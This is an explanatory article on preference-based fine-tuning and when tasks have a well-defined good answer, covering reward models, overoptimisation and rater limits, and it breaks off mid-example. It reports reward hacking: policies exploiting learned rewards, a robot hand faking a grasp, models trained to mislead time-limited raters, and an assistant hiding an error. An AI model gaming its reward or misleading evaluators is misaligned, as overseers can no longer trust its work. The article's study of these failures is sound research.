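# Which tasks have a well-defined good answer for preference-based fine-tuning

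## How models are trained on preferences, and five conditions for a good answer

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Before this stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then usually trains it on example answers that people have written. But for properties such as tone, politeness or creativity, nobody can write down the single correct response, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons. The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

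Preference-based fine-tuning assumes that "better" has a definite meaning for the task. It does for a sum, but it may not for a poem or for advice on whether to leave a job. Training runs the same way in both cases and produces a score for every answer, so a developer can't tell from the procedure alone when the assumption is false.

### From a choice to a trained model

Much later work follows a recipe from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who compare or score answers. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used to train a starting model. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst, so each ranking yielded between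 six and 36 pairs. Other developers show raters two answers at a time, with a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice between the two answers before training, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a language model altered so that it gives each answer a single score, and developers fit it so that higher scores predict raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

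P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

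loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. Over many comparisons in which raters choose A 73 times in 100, the average loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is about 1. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater will pick A.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, which the technical literature calls the policy, because it assigns each prompt a distribution over possible answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Raters take no part in this step. Left to itself, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting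 model. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and answers, of

r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The averaged penalty is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It slows overoptimisation, the point at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls, but does not rule it out.

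The training produced answers that the contractors preferred, as intended. They preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to "human values" at large.

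Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

r(A) = β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

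The prompt term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the engineering much simpler, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it still assumes that each answer has one underlying utility and that the Bradley-Terry model links utilities to choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) identifies two approximations in standard RLHF, one in turning pairwise choices into single scores and another in relying on a reward model for answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes only the second. A task on which "better" has no definite meaning is therefore as much of a problem for DPO as for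 RLHF.

### What the scores leave open

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2, and the chance of choosing A is still 73%. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can only reveal differences within that prompt, so a poem that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The zero point is a convention, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. No particular score means that an answer is acceptable, either. In Lambert's account, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and every answer shown may be wrong.

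The score gap between two answers to the same prompt is hard to interpret because different situations can produce the same gap. If 60% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score about 0.4 higher. A may be slightly better, and attentive raters find it a close call. A could also be far better, but the raters are rushing. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap by each rater's reliability, and in such a model a gap of 2 with a reliability of 0.2 produces the same 60% as a gap of 0.4 with a reliability of 1. Or the public may be split, with three-fifths firmly preferring A and two-fifths firmly preferring B.

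Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that produces the same percentage. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth 0. The rater therefore picks A in 60% of comparisons, although the rater's estimates of B average 4, compared with 1 for A.

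A good fit between formula and data also doesn't settle which of these situations holds. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the usual reading of the formula assumes. Every answer has a fixed true utility, each rater perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks the answer that then looks higher, and the differences in bias follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. On this reading, all the randomness comes from who happened to do the rating. But the same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the act of comparing, so it cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. The data seldom help, because developers typically put each answer into only one comparison. Raheja and Pochhi also cite a result that when raters fall into hidden types with different tastes, pairwise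 choices alone cannot identify the types, and rankings of three or more answers are needed.

Agreement rates have the same weakness. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate would be expected if every pair contained an answer that each contractor had an 84% chance of choosing, but also if 45% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the other 55% were coin tosses. Every comparison would be informative in the first case, while more than half would be uninformative in the second.

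Optimisation can turn a modest majority preference into a near-certain choice. In the 60% case, if β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the exact solution multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The trained policy then chooses A over B about 98% of the time. A developer wants this if A is slightly better, but if the public is split, two-fifths of people almost always get the answer they would reject. Casper and colleagues observe that standard methods treat differences among raters as noise and so favour the majority.

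### Rewards that need no rater

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a verifiable reward, which comes from a mechanical check such as a match with a known answer or a set of tests that a program must pass. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a stage that follows preference tuning. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek checked mathematical answers by rule and ran code against test cases, but used a learned reward model for questions with no definite right answer, such as creative writing. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that it used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final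 training stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is measured instead of doing the task better. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, also divides its whole reward system between tasks that can be checked mechanically and tasks that can't. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, but a mechanical check gives the same verdict every time and does not reward an answer for sounding confident. Tasks without such a check are harder to reward well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation among them, and some developers now score such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for the prompt, instead of an overall verdict.

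### Four meanings of "good answer"

Much confusion about preference data comes from using "good" in several senses at once. For example, if a tenant pastes in a rental contract and asks for a summary, a "good" summary could mean several things.

Whether the notice period in the summary matches the one in the contract does not depend on what anyone thinks of the summary. In this sense, a good answer is a correct one, and raters matter only because their judgments can help detect whether it is correct.

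Whether the summary should mention the clause on repairs is a matter of judgement, but people who know tenancy law and have read the contract would probably agree that leaving it out makes the summary worse. Here a good answer is whatever informed raters would agree on, so a hurried rater who has not read the contract can still get it wrong.

The tenant, however, may have a dog and want to know only about pets. On this reading, a good answer is the one this user wants, and even a well-informed panel may miss it. The InstructGPT team saw this problem in their own data, because their contractors had not written the prompts and had to infer what each user meant from the text alone.

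Finally, a developer may have to choose one style of summary for everybody. Some people like bullet points and others like prose, so a good style is whichever one the group would choose under some voting rule. Different rules can pick different winners from the same opinions. Liu and colleagues ask statisticians to consider, before fitting a model, whether the target should be average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a separate utility for each person, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

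A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons predicts what a rater drawn from the pool would choose, so it is closest to a vote among the people the developer hired. It is a proxy for correctness, informed agreement or the user's wishes only if the raters and the task meet further conditions.

### The five conditions

The table below lists those further things as five conditions, and the following sections test every kind of task against them.

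| Condition | What must hold | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Raters can tell the better answer from the worse | A rater who does not program prefers the tidier of two scripts, and it deletes the wrong files. |
| Stable | A rater would judge the same way again | A rater picks the formal reply on Monday and the friendly one on Friday, from the same pair. |
| Transitive | The comparisons fit one order | A rater prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for warmth, so no set of scores fits all three choices. |
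| Shared | Raters apply the same standard | Asked which reply to a grieving user is more helpful, one rater looks for practical steps and another for sympathy. |
| Robust | The score still tracks quality once a model is optimised for it | Raters slightly favour longer answers, and the trained model pads every reply. |

The list combines assumptions that different authors have named separately. Most come from Casper and colleagues, who divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They class careless mistakes by tired raters as tractable. The fundamental problems include that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well even with full information and unlimited time (checkable), that a single reward function represents a diverse society poorly (shared), and that strong optimisation tends to exploit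 any imperfect stand-in for a goal (robust). They also doubt that a reward function can represent even one person's values, since these depend on context and change over time, which bears on stability. Transitivity comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer one number and so puts the answers in a single order.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research, which has long shown that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper names three conditions under which a rater's response measures a preference. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging (well-defined constructs), their views must exist before the question and persist after it (stable attitudes), and the rating screen must record their judgement without distorting it (valid elicitation). The first two correspond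 to "shared" and "stable" in the table. Invalid elicitation has no row of its own because its effects fall under other conditions. If swapping the left and right answers changes the verdict, the verdict is not stable, and if the screen hides what matters, the answer is not checkable. Casper and colleagues describe a case of hidden information in which people judged a robot hand from flat images. The robot learned to place its hand in the line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked the same to the raters.

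All five conditions are matters of degree, and Ghafouri and colleagues, though sceptical, think that many ordinary comparisons plausibly meet their own conditions, particularly where one answer is clearly better. The list is necessary because meeting one condition is little evidence of meeting the others. Raters can agree and all be wrong, since people share misconceptions and fall for the same confident tone. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency while measuring something other than what the developer intended. And a group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's are transitive. In a Condorcet cycle, for example, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

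How much each failure matters depends on what a developer means by a "good answer". If it means a correct answer, better-qualified raters or a mechanical check might remove disagreement among raters, and the deciding condition is whether the answer can be checked. If it means the answer a particular user wants, raters need not share a standard, provided that the developer fits a separate score for each person and that each person's wishes stay stable long enough to measure. If it means the answer a group chooses, the voting rule exists to handle the lack of shared standards, and the developer has to defend that rule. All three targets need robustness, because a policy trained against a score will produce answers that no rater has compared, and the score has to be right about those as well.

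## Backflips and summaries: people recognise a good result

Preference-based training of language models grew out of experiments on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of its movements and asking which was better. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward formula for such a behaviour, but in a footnote to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, the researchers report that they wrote one in two hours. That formula also produced a backflip, though a much less elegant one.

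Backflips, simple games and short summaries come close to meeting all five conditions. The one that gave researchers most trouble was robustness.

### Learning from video clips

Raters compared two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them a tie, or clicked "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each clip as the sum of the scores of its moments. They also assumed that raters click at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The robot kept practising while people compared its recent clips and the reward model updated.

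For most of their tasks, the researchers had a true reward, such as the score in a game, and hid it from the policy so they could check the results against it. On eight simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy improved substantially on most of them and matched ordinary training on some.

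The team also measured the effect of human error by replacing the raters with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were between 50% and 100% as efficient as the program's. On Atari, training with human comparisons often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer comparisons from the program. With human raters, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, human raters produced better results than the game's own score did, because they rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for overtaking.

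These tasks suited comparisons because raters could see everything they needed on the screen and shared a standard for what counted as good, which came largely from the researchers' instructions. Contractors received a short guide to each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. The general instruction was to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For the one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height broke near-ties.

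Even this simple rule can violate transitivity. Suppose a rater can't see differences of less than three centimetres. Robot A moves 10 cm to the right, B moves 8 cm and C moves 6 cm, while C is the highest and A the lowest. The rater can't tell A and B apart on distance, so B wins on height, and C beats B for the same reason. But the rater can see that A moved further than C, so A beats C. Such cycles need some distances to be nearly equal, so they probably had little effect here.

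Two other failures had visible effects. In the first, the robot hand from the previous section only appeared to grasp its object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image so that raters could judge depth. The raters already knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't see clearly enough to tell whether the hand had made one.

The other failure appeared when people stopped giving feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The score from the reward model rose while the real game score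 collapsed. People's idea of good play had not changed, but the new policy had reached situations that the old comparisons did not cover.

### Judging a result and producing one

The people who trained the backflip could not have controlled the robot's joints themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves.

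Leike and colleagues support the claim that a result is often easier to check than to produce with an analogy from computer science. On a map of towns and roads, finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once can, with known methods, take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it. Most computer scientists believe many problems have this gap between finding and checking.

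The paper also gives exceptions. Judging a yes-or-no answer is as hard as working it out, although judging is easier again if the answer must come with an explanation. People also can't judge some results unaided, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects. Leike and colleagues propose using AI assistants to help with such evaluations. They expect this to work for research papers too, which other researchers dispute.

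The assumption that judging takes less effort than producing doesn't guarantee that the judgement is correct. The raters of the robot hand found their task easy but got it wrong. The assumption also covers only one user and one system. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, so their argument is about whether a user can check an answer, not whether people share a standard for judging it.

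Recognising a good backflip is much easier than producing one. The difference is smaller for a short summary, since anyone who can judge a summary can also write one. But people often write summaries that others consider mediocre, and most readers can tell when a summary has missed the point.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to Reddit posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships. Each post came with a short summary by the person who wrote it, which served as the reference. The team kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 18 to 36 words.

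In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, raters and researchers meant different things by quality, so the models produced summaries that the raters liked and the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore began by defining a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will read only the summary. In the raters' instructions, they listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also noted that there were no fixed rules for trading one against another.

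For a more detailed evaluation, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Each scale had written anchors. For example, a summary that left out at least one important piece of information scored 4 for coverage, and one with any statement that was not in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then gave new raters paid training with feedback, kept a chat room open for questions and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

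Raters agreed with one another on 72% of the summary comparisons in the training data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time on a much wider range of requests, so these rates do not show that summaries have a clearer standard. On summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

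Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, which is better evidence for a common standard. Some of that agreement may be deference to whoever argued most firmly. But we would also expect it if most disagreements arose because one person had missed something, and it fits the sense of "good" as what informed raters would agree on. Pooling judgements also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% for a single rater to 77% for the majority verdict of three.

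Some disagreements were more fundamental. In one post, a bride-to-be who grew up without her mother dreads crying when she tries on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. They could all see the same facts, but the instructions did not specify how to weigh broader coverage against a small error.

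The training worked well. Raters preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The rate was about 70% for a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, or about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. Raters gave the top overall mark to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the posters'. The posters had not written for these raters or followed these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the model summarised better than a careful person would.

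The reward model had learned much of the intended standard. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other raters preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model also nearly always gave a lower score to a summary that swapped the roles of the people involved. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

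Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise a policy against the reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, let each drift further from the starting model than the last, and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the predicted quality kept rising. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The most heavily optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and other summaries from that policy ended in "pls halp". Its KL divergence from the starting model was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the team's final models.

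### The shape of the decline

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. With this "gold" model they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

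This design guarantees four of the five conditions, leaving only robustness to test. The judge can't be wrong, because its verdict defines the right answer. It gives the same verdict every time, its scores put all answers in one order, and there is only one judge.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, involves no further training of the policy: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Larger n means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence from the starting model has a simple formula:

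KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and zero for the starting model's average score, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

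The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from the experiments.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
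| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first six answers. With 22,000 answers the result is no better than with six, and with 24 million it is no better than picking an answer at random. The proxy score rises with every row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance. Because α/β is in the exponent, small improvements in the reward model move the peak a lot. Raising α/β by 0.5 multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by e, about 2.7. In the experiments, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

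Several remedies helped less than expected. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but the improvement followed no clear rule. A larger policy started out better and improved less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

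Their explanation of the curves separates two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, both bell-shaped with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with a given proxy score is then

proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. On this account, the noise slows improvement but never lowers quality. A decline requires a consistent bias, such as one from a pattern that holds in the training data but not beyond it. If longer answers are usually better among those that raters compared, a reward model may reward length itself, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

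The gold model was only a stand-in for people. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and gave a higher score, 0.55, to an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, so training on human choices has this source of error as well as the one they measured.

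### What later work has changed

The curves also fit results beyond the original experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too when GPT-4 judged quality, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes.

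The main addition concerns data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much true improvement a given number of comparisons can support. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best answer in a set. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log m. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't guide further improvement, and more optimisation may make the answers worse.

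The returns on data are therefore small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%. Doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, measuring the peak gold score as the data grew. The rule fitted closely, although for the smallest proxy they could not distinguish it from growth in plain log M. It also held fairly well when random noise changed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human raters or with full training of a policy.

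Fresh comparisons are still the most direct remedy, as they were in Pong. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score if the constants stayed the same across rounds. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four.

Even where the standard is clear, a reward model stops tracking it after enough optimisation, and raters can't tell from the model's score when this happens. Stiennon and colleagues found the limit by showing the optimised summaries to people, who could easily see that the text had become garbled. With a long document or a large program, raters may not have the evidence to notice the decline.

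## Long passages and code: a right answer exists but the rater may not see it

A question about a long story can have one correct answer that many raters would miss if they had only three minutes to look for it. They may then disagree as much as they would about a poem. We can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the task has no correct answer or has one that the raters couldn't check, but giving raters more time and evidence can help separate the two cases. The task has a correct answer if careful raters who have read everything converge on one, and it may not have one if they still disagree.

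Reading comprehension and programming are useful for studying this problem because researchers can get gold labels, the verdicts they take as correct, without relying on hurried raters.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on both tasks and measured how often people approved the answers and how often the answers were correct. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, the only one that training maximises, is an automatic stand-in for that verdict. If it misses the same errors as the raters, training can raise approval without making more answers correct.

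The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct choice. Wen and colleagues kept that choice and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

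For the reading task, the researchers tried training with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. The other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

The team had no large set of human verdicts on the programs, so it first watched how raters checked them. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In training, the team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a 0.59 correlation with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that between their verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

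Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All raters saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

After training, raters approved more answers in every setting, but correctness hardly improved.

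| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

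The last column gives the false positive rate on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so a rater who guessed would be wrong about half the time. Raters on this task did only a little better than that before training, and they did worse than guessing after training with the task-specific reward.

In each setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The raters didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. One rater was certain that a program was correct, and it passed all four of the rater's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

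The team also trained models directly on the true reward. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. These tasks therefore had a standard that a model could learn, and the choice of training reward determined whether correctness improved.

### What the judge was shown

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. The models could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story.

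The policy lacked most of the story too. The code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens, although the model could have read about 4,000. Chandna and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that about 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to settle the answer. A policy that answered the other 13% or so correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time, so accuracy could not rise far above chance. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policies each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it for about 98% of questions.

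They then fixed the set-up by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with a newer model that can handle long texts (Llama 3.1), and making the policy give its reasons before its answer. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompt but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the text. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although they attribute it entirely to the missing text in their summary. The new model or the new prompt must also have mattered, and they did not test those two separately.

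The re-examination also repeated only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but they did not rerun the training. They would be somewhat surprised if those flaws explained most of the programming result. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that these experiments show little about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

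Wen's team replied that the limits were a realistic part of the design. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, as earlier studies had done with their judges. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have to do so. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier studies had other information.

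The reply partly justifies cutting the reward model's text. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so a rater with three minutes can only search the passage. It is a weaker defence of cutting the policy's text, because a developer who wants correct answers would at least give the policy the whole story.

The finding that human raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still holds. But the reading result comes from training where the reward could not identify a correct answer and the policy could seldom find one. The programming result is better evidence that ordinary optimisation can make errors harder to notice, though its reward was also a much weaker check than the full set of tests.

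The original experiment and the rerun used the same stories, questions and correct answers, but the training signal reflected those answers only when the judge could see the text. A developer therefore has to check both whether a task has a correct answer and whether whoever scores it has the evidence to recognise one.

### Scoring what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In their model, the rater forms a belief about the hidden part and judges by the expected value under that belief. RLHF then learns

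apparent value = the sum, over all explanations of what the rater saw, of (belief in the explanation × its true value)

Two outcomes that look identical to the rater get the same score, however different they are. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because raters still can't tell the outcomes apart.

For example, suppose an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, which succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 and the second program adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 10 if the assistant hid the error message, because the rater minds the concealment. Lang and colleagues use the same example, but the odds of success and the extra penalty for hiding an error are chosen here for easy arithmetic.

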